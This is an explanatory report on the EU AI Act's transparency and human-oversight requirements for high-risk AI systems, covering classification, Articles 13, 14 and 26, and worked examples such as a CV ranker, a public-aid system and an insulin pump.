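# Transparency and human oversight as complementary safeguards for high-risk AI systems

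## High-risk AI systems and who is responsible for them

Transparency and human oversight are two safeguards that lawmakers require for AI systems whose errors can do serious harm. Transparency here mostly means that a system's developer must tell the organisations that use it what it can do, where it fails and how to read its results. Human oversight means that a person can monitor the system in use, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Laws usually impose the two together, on the reasoning that people cannot supervise a system they do not understand, and that knowing its faults is of little use if they have no power to act on them.

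The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets out this pairing in detail. The EU adopted it in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The Act grades AI systems by risk and bans a few practices, such as social scoring. In *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the law firm Matheson expects most systems, such as spam filters, to carry almost no duties. High-risk AI systems lie between these extremes. Companies may sell and use them only under strict requirements, because they could harm health, safety or fundamental rights.

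### Two ways to become high-risk

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of what people use it for or because of the product it belongs to. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article's amended wording.

Annex III lists the sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter is a typical example. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview, also lists exam scoring and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan.

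The exact boundaries of these areas are less clear, and in May 2026 the Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026). According to Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, the draft counts a tool that gives job applicants a suitability score as high-risk even if a human recruiter makes the final decision. Credit checks for a mortgage or a bank account are also high-risk, but those for a premium credit card are not. The law firm Arthur Cox draws a general rule from the same draft: human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it has no effect on classification. A company therefore cannot avoid the rules by putting a person at the end of the process, since the rules themselves require human oversight.

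Annex III systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work, and tools that improve something a person has already finished. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning before selling the system, and must register the system. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people by automatically evaluating their personal data, so most CV rankers and credit scorers probably do not qualify.

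Annex I instead lists EU product laws, including those on lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. Simon and colleagues use the draft's example of a lift. A system that monitors cable wear and shuts the lift down is a safety component. So is one that controls how fast the doors close, since a malfunction could injure somebody, but one that only optimises the order of stops is not. For medical devices, the threshold is roughly Class IIa, the EU's second-lowest device class, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

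The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, but for products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, lawmakers have to write them into the sector's own rules. The 2026 amendment lets the Commission reduce the requirements for Section A products where the product law already protects people at least as well, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

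### Provider, deployer, overseer, affected person

Suppose a software company develops a CV-ranking tool and sells it to a supermarket chain. The software company is the provider, and the chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The recruiter whom the chain has told to supervise the tool is the overseer. Applicants whose CVs the tool ranks are the affected persons.

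The provider chose the training data, ran the tests and saw where accuracy dropped, and it can redesign the system if something is wrong. It knows much less about how the system performs in use, because it relies on whatever logs it controls and on what deployers report back. If the provider has reason to think the system breaches the Act, it must fix, disable, withdraw or recall it.

The deployer knows its vacancies, applicants and staff, but it knows the software largely through the instructions for use, which the provider must supply with every high-risk system. It decides whether to use the tool at all, for which jobs, on what input data and under whose supervision. Under Article 26, it must follow the instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk, it must also suspend use and alert the provider and the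 authorities.

The Act refers to overseers, as this report calls them, as "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". The deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The overseer is the one who sees the individual case, such as a CV and its score, and can set the score aside. But what the overseer knows about the system usually comes from information written by the provider and passed on by the deployer. The overseer's power to intervene also depends on both, since the provider has to build in the means and the deployer has to grant the authority.

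The applicant typically knows the least about the tool, but may be the only one who can tell at a glance that it has misread a career break. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must inform those people that they are subject to the system. The applicant cannot stop or correct the system, but has some recourse afterwards. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on an Annex III system significantly and adversely affects them. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think someone has breached the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

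A deployer legally becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The same happens if it adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose, such as when a personnel department uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job candidates. An organisation can also be both provider and deployer, as when a bank develops a credit model for its own use.

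### The seven requirements

Every high-risk AI system, apart from the Section B products, must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The provider is responsible for meeting them.

- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider must identify risks throughout the system's life, take measures against them, and judge whether the risk that remains is acceptable.
- **Article 10, data:** training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias.
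- **Article 11, technical documentation:** before sale, the provider must draw up a file from which authorities can assess whether the system complies.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists.
- **Article 13, transparency:** deployers must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, with the help of instructions for use.
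- **Article 14, human oversight:** people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system must perform at an appropriate level, withstand errors and resist attack.

Several of these requirements concern information, with the technical file meant for the authorities and the instructions for use meant for the deployer. Article 50 is also called a transparency provision, but it is about telling the public that they are talking to a machine or looking at synthetic content.

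The Act treats the seven requirements as a set, and Article 9 requires the provider to consider how they interact when it applies them together. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, goes further and treats the six requirements other than human oversight as the dimensions along which a person oversees a system. It identifies transparency and risk management as the two that oversight depends on most.

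### What makes the requirements bite

Before a provider can sell a high-risk system, it must show that the system meets Articles 9 to 15. AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline* (2025) describes two forms of this conformity assessment. Under internal control, the provider itself checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. Under the other procedure, a notified body, which is an officially designated independent assessor, examines the quality management system and the documentation. In both cases, the provider then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

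The form of conformity assessment depends on the system. In seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment, education and credit, providers assess their own systems through internal control. Biometric systems need assessment by a notified body unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications. Annex I products follow the assessment procedure in their own product law, which must also cover the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. An outside assessor will therefore normally review a medical device's oversight arrangements before it reaches patients, while outside review is not required for a hiring tool. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas.

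Self-assessment depends heavily on what the requirements mean, and the Act words them loosely, with terms such as "sufficiently transparent". Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to settle what these terms mean. Once the Official Journal publishes the reference to a standard, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. Providers do not have to follow a standard, but those that do not must document how else they comply.

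The standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standardisation bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management systems, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. AESIA's list of drafts includes prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document. If the standards do not arrive, the Commission can adopt its own common specifications, which would carry the same presumption.

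Under Article 99, a provider or deployer that breaches its obligations for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). This includes a provider whose system falls short on Article 13 or 14, because providers must ensure compliance with both. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and the logs. When they do so for a hiring tool, it may be the first time an outsider checks whether a recruiter could really have overruled it.

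### A timetable that has slipped

These requirements do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed both dates, partly because standards were missing. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), less than a week before the first deadline. Annex III duties now apply from 2 December 2027 and Annex I duties from 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, therefore, no authority can fine anyone for breaching Article 13 or 14, and there is no enforcement record to show whether the two articles work.

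Official guidance is also incomplete. The Commission has issued guidelines on the definition of an AI system and on the prohibited practices. On 20 July 2026 it added guidelines on transparency obligations, as Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, but those concern Article 50. The guidelines on high-risk classification were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June.

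Providers and deployers most need guidance on the substance of Articles 9 to 15 and on their own obligations. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both among the guidelines planned for 2026, along with a template for assessing the impact on fundamental rights and guidance on substantial modification. The 2026 date is not very reliable, given what happened to the classification guidelines. Until the Commission publishes the guidance, national authorities have to fill the gap. AESIA has done so at length, but its guides date from December 2025, before the Omnibus, and are not binding.

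### Two worked cases

AESIA illustrates its guides with invented but realistic systems, described in an introductory volume (AESIA, 2025). Two of them are useful here because one falls under Annex III and the other under Annex I.

The first is a system that grants public aid automatically. It uses data about a family and the aid it has requested to predict the family's short-term risk of social exclusion, and directly determines whether the family receives aid and how much. The deployer is a public administration. The system is high-risk under Annex III because it determines access to public benefits.

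The other is a smart insulin pump, which is high-risk under Annex I because it is a medical device. It records blood sugar, activity, pulse and blood oxygen, predicts a trend from them, delivers insulin without waiting for approval, and sends alarms to the patient and the doctor. The deployer is the hospital that provides the doctor with the system. The patient wears the pump all day but has none of a deployer's duties under the Act, which exempts personal, non-professional use.

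## Transparency: what must be disclosed, and to whom

The administration that runs AESIA's automatic aid system needs to know how often the system misjudges a family. A family that is refused aid wants to know why. A market surveillance authority wants proof that the provider tested the system. The AI Act has separate duties for these cases, all commonly called transparency, so it helps to ask what each one requires someone to disclose, to whom, and for what purpose.

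The main transparency duty for high-risk AI systems is the one providers owe to deployers under Article 13. The July 2026 amendment did not change this article. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* has the same wording that AESIA (2025) reproduced in its December 2025 transparency guide, so the guide is still current on this article.

### Article 13, paragraph by paragraph

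Paragraph 1 requires the system itself to be designed so that it is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, so a provider cannot comply with paperwork alone. A recruiter who sees the number 74 next to a CV interprets it correctly if she knows that it ranks the applicant against the others and is not a 74% chance of doing well in the job. She could still use it inappropriately, for instance by applying the tool to a type of job on which the provider never tested it.

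The paragraph also sets a rough standard for transparency, whose type and degree must allow the provider and the deployer to meet their own obligations in Section 3 of the same chapter. For the deployer, these include monitoring the system and suspending its use if it presents a risk. A deployer that cannot tell when the system is going wrong therefore has too little information, even if the manual is long.

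Paragraph 2 requires instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear, and relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. Conciseness can conflict with completeness, and the Act does not fix the level of detail. In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2025) points out that deployers receive only a selection of the information in the technical documentation. He takes this as a sign that summaries are acceptable, and they also protect trade secrets. But a summary must be detailed enough to inform the deployer. For example, a single average accuracy figure would not be enough if it concealed poor performance for a particular group.

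Paragraph 3 lists the minimum contents of the instructions:

- (a) The provider's identity and contact details. AESIA wants a working support channel behind them. In its example, a doctor notices an unusual insulin dose, acts on her own medical judgement and opens a request with the provider.
- (b)(i) The system's intended purpose.
- (b)(ii) The accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that the deployer can expect, with the metrics used and any circumstances that could change them. A CV ranker might do worse on translated CVs, for example.
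- (b)(iii) Circumstances, in normal use or foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The aid system holds data about children, and AESIA treats the use of that data for anything else as a risk to plan for.
- (b)(iv) Where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output, such as a display of the facts that counted most.
- (b)(v) When appropriate, performance for particular people or groups. AESIA's aid system learned mostly from decades of data on traditional families, so caseworkers need to know how it treats single parents.
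- (b)(vi) When appropriate, specifications for input data, or relevant information about the training, validation and testing data. A family with no income record at all may be a case that the aid system cannot handle.
- (b)(vii) Where applicable, information for interpreting the output, such as what a score of 74 means.
- (c) Changes to the system that the provider had already planned at the first conformity assessment.
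- (d) The human oversight measures under Article 14, including technical aids for interpreting output.
- (e) The computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance, including software updates. For an insulin pump this could include how often someone must replace the sensor.
- (f) Where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

How a provider describes the system's intended purpose in the manual, advertising and technical documentation is also central to whether the system is classified as high-risk, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* in the newsletter datalawgy.

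Accuracy is harder to state than item (b)(ii) suggests. A provider can often check a medical system against what happened to the patients, but in hiring, as Schnurr notes, it is unclear what standard defines the right candidate. A claim that a CV ranker is 90% accurate may therefore mean only that its results match past recruiters' decisions 90% of the time, and the instructions would need to disclose this for the figure to be useful.

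Item (c) is worded to cover only changes planned in advance, such as retraining the CV ranker every quarter. AESIA reads it as a general duty to tell deployers about changes, including the gradual loss of accuracy that occurs when new data stops resembling the training data. Such a duty would be useful, but it goes beyond the wording. Schnurr's proposal is also broader than item (c). Each new release would come with a changelog, as ordinary software often does, that also lists newly discovered risks and limitations.

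He also suggests that providers build on model cards, the short documents in which many developers already describe a model's intended use, training and test results. These would supply much of what item (b) requires, but they usually contain little about risks and describe only the model, not the whole system around it. A hospital needs to know about the pump's sensors and alarms as well as the model that predicts blood sugar.

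### Ways to make a model understandable

Many AI systems run on neural networks, which combine up to billions of numbers, called parameters, to produce an output. Publishing these parameters would not help much because, as Schnurr observes, someone who has every parameter of a large language model is hardly closer to understanding it. He distinguishes broad interpretability, or understanding how a system works in general, from narrow interpretability, or understanding why it produced a particular output.

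One way to achieve the narrow kind of transparency is to use a model simple enough to read directly. Suppose the aid system gave a household 4 points for a low income, 2 for each school-age child and 3 for a dependent relative, and granted aid at 8 points or more. A caseworker could check any decision by hand and see what would have changed it. A low-income household with one child would get 6 points and no aid, but a dependent relative would have raised its score to 9, enough to qualify.

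Linear regressions and decision trees work in roughly this way, though some are easier to read than others. Anyone can read the rules of a tree with hundreds of branches one at a time, but nobody could hold them all in their head.

If the model is too complex to read, the provider can add an explanation after the fact. LIME, a widely used technique, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model, and fits a simple model to the results. The caseworker might then learn that this family's income counted heavily in its favour and its address slightly against it.

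But this describes the simple stand-in, which may not match what the original model did. Schnurr also notes that LIME can produce contradictory explanations for the same case, that a developer can manipulate explanations of this kind, and that some methods need a great deal of computing power. Experiments have found that a wrong but plausible explanation can also mislead people in later cases.

AESIA favors counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. In its example, the aid system rejects a family's application and gives the explanation that it would have been approved if the family had included a dependent relative whom the system had detected. This is often what a person most wants to know. Anyone can work it out from the rules of a readable model, but a neural network again requires a separate technique, and somebody has to check the explanation it produces.

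Facts about a system's accuracy and limits indicate where to be careful, though they don't explain any single output. For example, they might show that the aid system misjudged 6% of test families overall but 19% of those without an income record (invented figures). A provider can also have the system report how uncertain each judgment is. Schnurr thinks this may sometimes reduce risk more than an explanation would. A caseworker can then review the most uncertain cases first, even without knowing what caused the uncertainty.

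### How much is "sufficiently transparent"?

The two guides give rather different answers for neural networks. AESIA defines a transparent system as one that everyone who creates or interacts with it can fully interpret and understand. No large neural network meets that definition, and AESIA acknowledges that explanation tools do not make one fully transparent. It advises choosing the simplest model that can perform the task and considering whether a small gain in accuracy is worth the loss of clarity. It would build both of its example systems with decision trees and linear regressions, and it warns that providers of high-risk systems may have to give up models that nobody can interpret.

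Schnurr concludes that facts about a system's capabilities, limitations and risks will generally be enough. On his reading, a provider needs an interpretable model or after-the-fact explanations only when nothing else would address a particular risk. He cites Panigutti and colleagues, who reached a similar view of the Act's first draft. CERRE's project had support or input from members including Amazon and Microsoft, which would benefit from this less demanding interpretation, although the paper presents the views as the author's own.

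The wording mostly supports Schnurr. Article 13 does not prohibit any type of model, and its items on explaining and interpreting output apply only "where applicable". But paragraph 1 has no such qualification, and general facts about a system are not always enough to meet its requirement. A recruiter who knows that the tool misjudges one CV in ten does not know which one. That may not matter much if she reads every CV anyway, but if the score is nearly all she has, she needs some information about the individual case, whether an explanation or a measure of uncertainty.

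Schnurr holds that simpler, more readable models usually lose some accuracy, though he acknowledges that proponents of interpretable models dispute this. The loss tends to be small for tables of figures and much larger for text or video. AESIA's preference for readable models therefore looks sensible for the aid system, which works from household data and makes uncertain predictions at best. That preference would be harder to follow for a tool that assesses recorded job interviews. For the insulin pump, where a less accurate prediction could mean a worse dose, AESIA makes the same choice without giving a separate reason.

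A harmonised standard could settle some of this, but none on transparency is finished. AESIA lists a combined draft, which the standardisation bodies have since split into three parts. The first, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, now covers only logging and went out for comment in May 2026. The part on human oversight, listed in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for comment until 7 October.

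CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* also has a separate part on transparency, which its summary describes as not specific to any sector. That may limit how much this part can resolve. Schnurr argues that the right metrics and the need for explanations differ so much between areas such as medicine and hiring that each area needs its own guidance.

### Other duties called transparency

Article 13 governs the information a provider must give to a deployer. The Act's other disclosure duties have different recipients, and a provider or deployer can comply with one duty and still breach another.

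| Duty | Who informs whom | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use, Article 13 | Provider informs deployer | Capabilities, limits, risks, oversight measures | Correct interpretation and use |
| Workplace notice, Article 26(7) | Employer informs affected workers and their representatives | That the workers will be subject to a high-risk system | Warning before use begins |
| Notice to affected persons, Article 26(11) | Deployer of an Annex III system informs affected persons | That they are subject to the system | Awareness that a system is involved |
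| Explanation of a decision, Article 86 | Deployer informs an affected person who asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Understanding and contesting the decision |
| Disclosure of AI, Article 50 | Provider or deployer informs the people exposed | That they are dealing with AI or synthetic content | Less deception |
| Technical documentation, Article 11 | Provider informs authorities and notified bodies | Detailed evidence of design and testing | Assessment of compliance |
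| Logs, Article 12 | Provider and deployer keep records that authorities can demand | Events during operation | Tracing what happened |
| Registration, Article 49 | Provider, or a public authority as deployer, informs mainly the public | Basic facts about the system | Public scrutiny |

Article 50 causes the most confusion because its title includes "transparency" and it has received most of the official attention. According to RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act*, providers must design systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to synthetic content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, as well as texts on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed, with some exceptions.

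These duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) notes that they have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 13 will not apply until well over a year after that date. InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026) reports that the guidelines appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November.

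One system can fall under both transparency requirements. If a retailer uses a chatbot to interview and score job applicants, Article 50 requires that the applicants know they are talking to a machine, and Article 13 requires that the retailer know how reliable the scores are. An opening line such as "I am an AI assistant" addresses only the Article 50 requirement.

Registration is mainly for the public, but it also restricts some deployers. Under Article 26(8), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a public authority that finds an Annex III system missing from the EU database must not use it and must inform the provider or distributor. The administration in AESIA's example would therefore have to check the database before using the aid system to make decisions.

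Authorities get the most access to information about high-risk AI systems. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, distinguishes two reasons why outsiders cannot examine AI systems: some models are too complex to follow, and some are secret. Even a decision tree is a black box to anyone the provider refuses to show it to. Trade secret protection has no time limit, but EU trade secrets law permits disclosure to authorities where other rules require it in the public interest.

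Söderlund argues that the AI Act uses this opening to establish what she calls qualified transparency, in which expert bodies with a duty of confidentiality may inspect a system in full on behalf of the public, who don't have the same access. This lets the provider keep its competitive advantage while still allowing an independent body to check its claims.

She also sees limits. Most providers assess their own systems, so an authority may never open the file unless something prompts it to. National authorities also have a very wide range of systems to supervise. Full access removes the secrecy, but a neural network is still as hard for an inspector to understand as for anyone else.

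### What affected persons are told

Article 13 gives a job applicant no right to learn that a CV ranker scores people with career breaks too low. Schnurr notes that the article addresses deployers and does not mention end users. It does not mention affected persons as recipients either. Critics often object to this, since the applicant has more at stake than the company that bought the tool. The usual reply is that a 60-page manual would be of little use to her and that other articles give her what she needs.

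The EU AI Act gives a person affected by a high-risk AI system some information about it. The notice under Article 26(11) tells her that the system is in use, but the deployer does not have to say how well it works. Article 86 entitles her to more, but only after a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure. A patient whose insulin pump is high-risk under Annex I can therefore rely on neither article.

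Article 86 is not entirely clear about what an explanation must contain. Schnurr reads it as requiring an explanation of the system's role in the procedure, rather than of its output. That reading works if a recruiter consults a score and then decides for her own reasons, but less well for AESIA's aid system, where the output is the decision. The deployer also owes the family the main elements of the decision, and it seems hard to provide those without explaining why the system rated the family's risk as it did.

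The deployer depends on the provider to do that, but the rules seem to leave a gap. The standard in Article 13(1) refers to the obligations in Section 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies. A provider could therefore argue that it gave the deployer enough to use and monitor the system, and that the standard never covered answering refused applicants. Item (b)(iv) helps only if the system has some ability to explain its output. A careful deployer would ask for that ability in the purchase contract.

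AESIA goes further than the law here. In its examples, the aid system gives families the reasons for a refusal in plain language, and the pump explains doses to the patient much as a doctor would at a check-up. It also advises that an explanation to one family member should not reveal another's finances. This is good practice, but a provider that gave full information to the hospital but none to the patient would not breach Article 13. Patients and applicants may have rights under other laws, including access rights under data protection law, although Söderlund notes that trade secrets can limit those.

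### Instructions that the overseer never reads

A provider can disclose everything required without the information reaching the person who needs it. The CV ranker's instructions could be complete and correct, and warn clearly about career breaks, yet never reach the recruiter who supervises the tool because the supermarket chain's purchasing department filed them away.

The provider has probably complied with Article 13, because comprehensible instructions accompanied the system and the deployer had them. The article does not oblige anyone to pass them on inside the company. Any breach would be the chain's, because Article 26 makes it responsible for choosing a competent overseer. That article does not expressly require the chain to hand over the manual either, but a recruiter who does not know about the tool's main fault is hardly competent to supervise it. AESIA says more directly that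 the deployer must distribute the information to the staff responsible for the system. The last of the 32 documents it suggests is a record of how the deployer gave them access.

Blame is harder to assign if the recruiter receives the instructions but cannot follow them. Article 13 requires the instructions to be comprehensible "to deployers", but the deployer here is a supermarket chain, and its employees are the ones who read them. Schnurr infers from the article's references to interpreting output that it should help the people who act on the deployer's behalf. If so, a provider that knows recruiters will supervise its tool but writes the instructions for statisticians has breached Article 13, even if everything in them is true. But if a recruiter with ordinary training would have understood the instructions, and the chain appointed someone with no training, the chain is at fault. The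 provider and the chain will each have an incentive to blame the other, and there are no decisions yet to show how an authority would decide between them.

The law therefore requires disclosure to the deployer, who may not be the person who needs the information in practice. Information about career breaks helps only if it reaches the person looking at the CV. This is a reason to take the design duty in paragraph 1 as seriously as the instructions. AESIA recommends that providers build interfaces that present information in language suited to each type of user. A short warning beside the score, shown whenever a CV contains a career break, would reach the recruiter even if the purchasing department never passed on the instructions.

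## Human oversight: what a person must be able to do

A recruiter warned that the CV ranker misjudges career breaks must also be able to act on that warning. If the software has already sent the rejection email, or her manager expects her to accept the scores, the warning does not help the applicant. Article 14 of the AI Act therefore describes human oversight as a set of abilities, and a provider does not comply merely by having someone sit in front of the system.

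The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. A recruiter who conscientiously approves every ranking but never catches a mistake would fail that test. The EDPS does not offer the test as a legal interpretation, and the Act requires effective oversight without defining it.

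### Design for oversight, in proportion to the risk

The duty in Article 14 falls mainly on providers. The European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14*, marks no changes from the July 2026 amendment.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Telling the deployer to "check the results" is not enough if the design makes checking impossible. If the CV ranker shows the recruiter only the top 20 of 200 applicants, she can question their order, but she will never notice a good applicant whom the tool wrongly ranked 150th.

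Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. This applies especially to risks that persist despite the other requirements.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An EDPS checklist (2026) applies the same idea to automated decisions in general, with more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high. An insulin pump that acts within minutes needs different measures from a tool that ranks CVs for a recruiter who has a week to decide.

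The provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the CV ranker, the provider would build in a button that moves an applicant onto the interview list, while the deployer would have a second recruiter check 30 rejected applications each week. In either case, the provider has to identify the measure before the system goes on sale.

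*Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), in the Act's preamble, adds that oversight measures should, where appropriate, include built-in limits that the system cannot override, such as a maximum insulin dose. It also says that systems should have mechanisms that help the overseer decide if, when and how to intervene. The preamble helps to interpret the articles but imposes no duties itself.

### The five abilities in paragraph 4

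Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

**Understand and monitor (a).** Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies. An official who supervises AESIA's aid system should know that it was trained mostly on data from traditional families. She should also be able to notice a sudden drop in approvals for single parents. She needs figures on many cases to do this, because she could not detect the drop from a single file.

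**Awareness of automation bias (b).** Overseers must be able to stay aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much. Under the Act, this is particularly important for systems that make recommendations to people. AESIA (2025) suggests a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In its example, the pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the error and enter the right dose. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could hurt someone.

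**Interpret the output (c).** Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. For example, a recruiter needs to know that a score of 74 is a ranking and not a probability.

**Disregard, override or reverse (d).** Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter disregards a score if she reads the CV as though there were none. She overrides it if she puts a low-ranked applicant on the interview list, and she reverses it if she reopens an application that the tool has already rejected. Some outputs cannot be reversed. Nobody can take back the dose an insulin pump has injected, so someone or something has to prevent a wrong dose beforehand.

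**Intervene or stop (e).** Overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". This is easy for a hiring tool, because CV screening can be delayed. A pump that switches off may leave the patient without insulin, so its safe state might be a fixed dose that the doctor set in advance, combined with an alarm. AESIA expects every high-risk system to have a means of immediate deactivation and a continuity plan for the work the system was doing.

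### Two people for remote biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) break the Act's definition into three conditions: the system's purpose is to identify people, it does so without their active involvement, typically at a distance, and it compares their biometric data, such as their face or way of walking, with a reference database.

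A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in her passport only verifies that she is who she claims to be, so the rule does not apply. If the gate also checks her face against a criminal database, it performs remote biometric identification.

The deployer of such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium lawfully used cameras to look for banned fans, one guard's confirmation of a match would not be enough to turn someone away.

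The preamble justifies this by the serious consequences of a wrong match, but keeps the burden low. The two people can work for the same organisation or different ones, one of them can be the system's operator, and automatic log entries can be enough to record their checks. The value of the second check then depends largely on whether the two people verify the match "separately". A second guard who can see that the first has already confirmed the match may simply agree, in which case the second check would add little.

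The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law exempts them because the rule would be disproportionate. In these areas, a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

Other safeguards still apply to police use. Article 26(10), in the European Commission's copy, covers identification after the event, for instance from recorded footage. Police who use a system this way in a targeted search for a suspect need authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding. The exception is when they use it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts. They also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, though a check by one officer might satisfy this requirement.

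### Competence, training, authority and support

Article 14 gives the overseer the technical means to oversee the system, but the deployer chooses the overseer and sets her working conditions. Under Article 26(2), she must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Suppose the supermarket chain's CV ranker puts a well-qualified applicant near the bottom because she spent three years caring for her father. The software has every feature that Article 14 requires. She can still be rejected wrongly in four ways:

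- **No competence:** the overseer comes from the IT department and does not know what the job involves, so he cannot tell that she is qualified.
- **No training:** an experienced recruiter has never learned about the fault with career breaks, and assumes that the low score reflects something she missed.
- **No authority:** the recruiter knows that the score is wrong, but only head office can change the interview list.
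- **No support:** the recruiter has the knowledge and the power, but also 300 applications to clear by lunchtime.

In all four cases, the chain could truthfully tell the applicant that a person had reviewed her application.

The EDPS describes two real systems that failed in similar ways. In 2020, Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The second system was the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control software, which sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots with inadequate training and limited information about the software struggled to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Neither system fell under the AI Act, but systems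 that do could have the same weaknesses.

An overseer can also have formal authority but lack it in practice. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. A chain that asks recruiters to justify every override in writing, but never to justify agreeing, would make them more hesitant.

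"Support" is the vaguest of the four terms. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists workload, task complexity and the work environment among the factors thought to cause automation bias, so support presumably includes enough time per case. But the Act sets no maximum caseload, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures.

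### Approving, stepping in and reviewing afterwards

An overseer can approve each decision before it takes effect, watch a system that acts by itself and step in when there is an alert, or review its decisions afterwards. People often call the first approach "human in the loop".

Approval can stop an error before it harms anyone, but it is slow and can become a formality. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers had the final say on each suspect, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. This frequent agreement makes an officer's signature weak evidence of independent judgement, although it does not prove automation bias, since the tool may often have been right.

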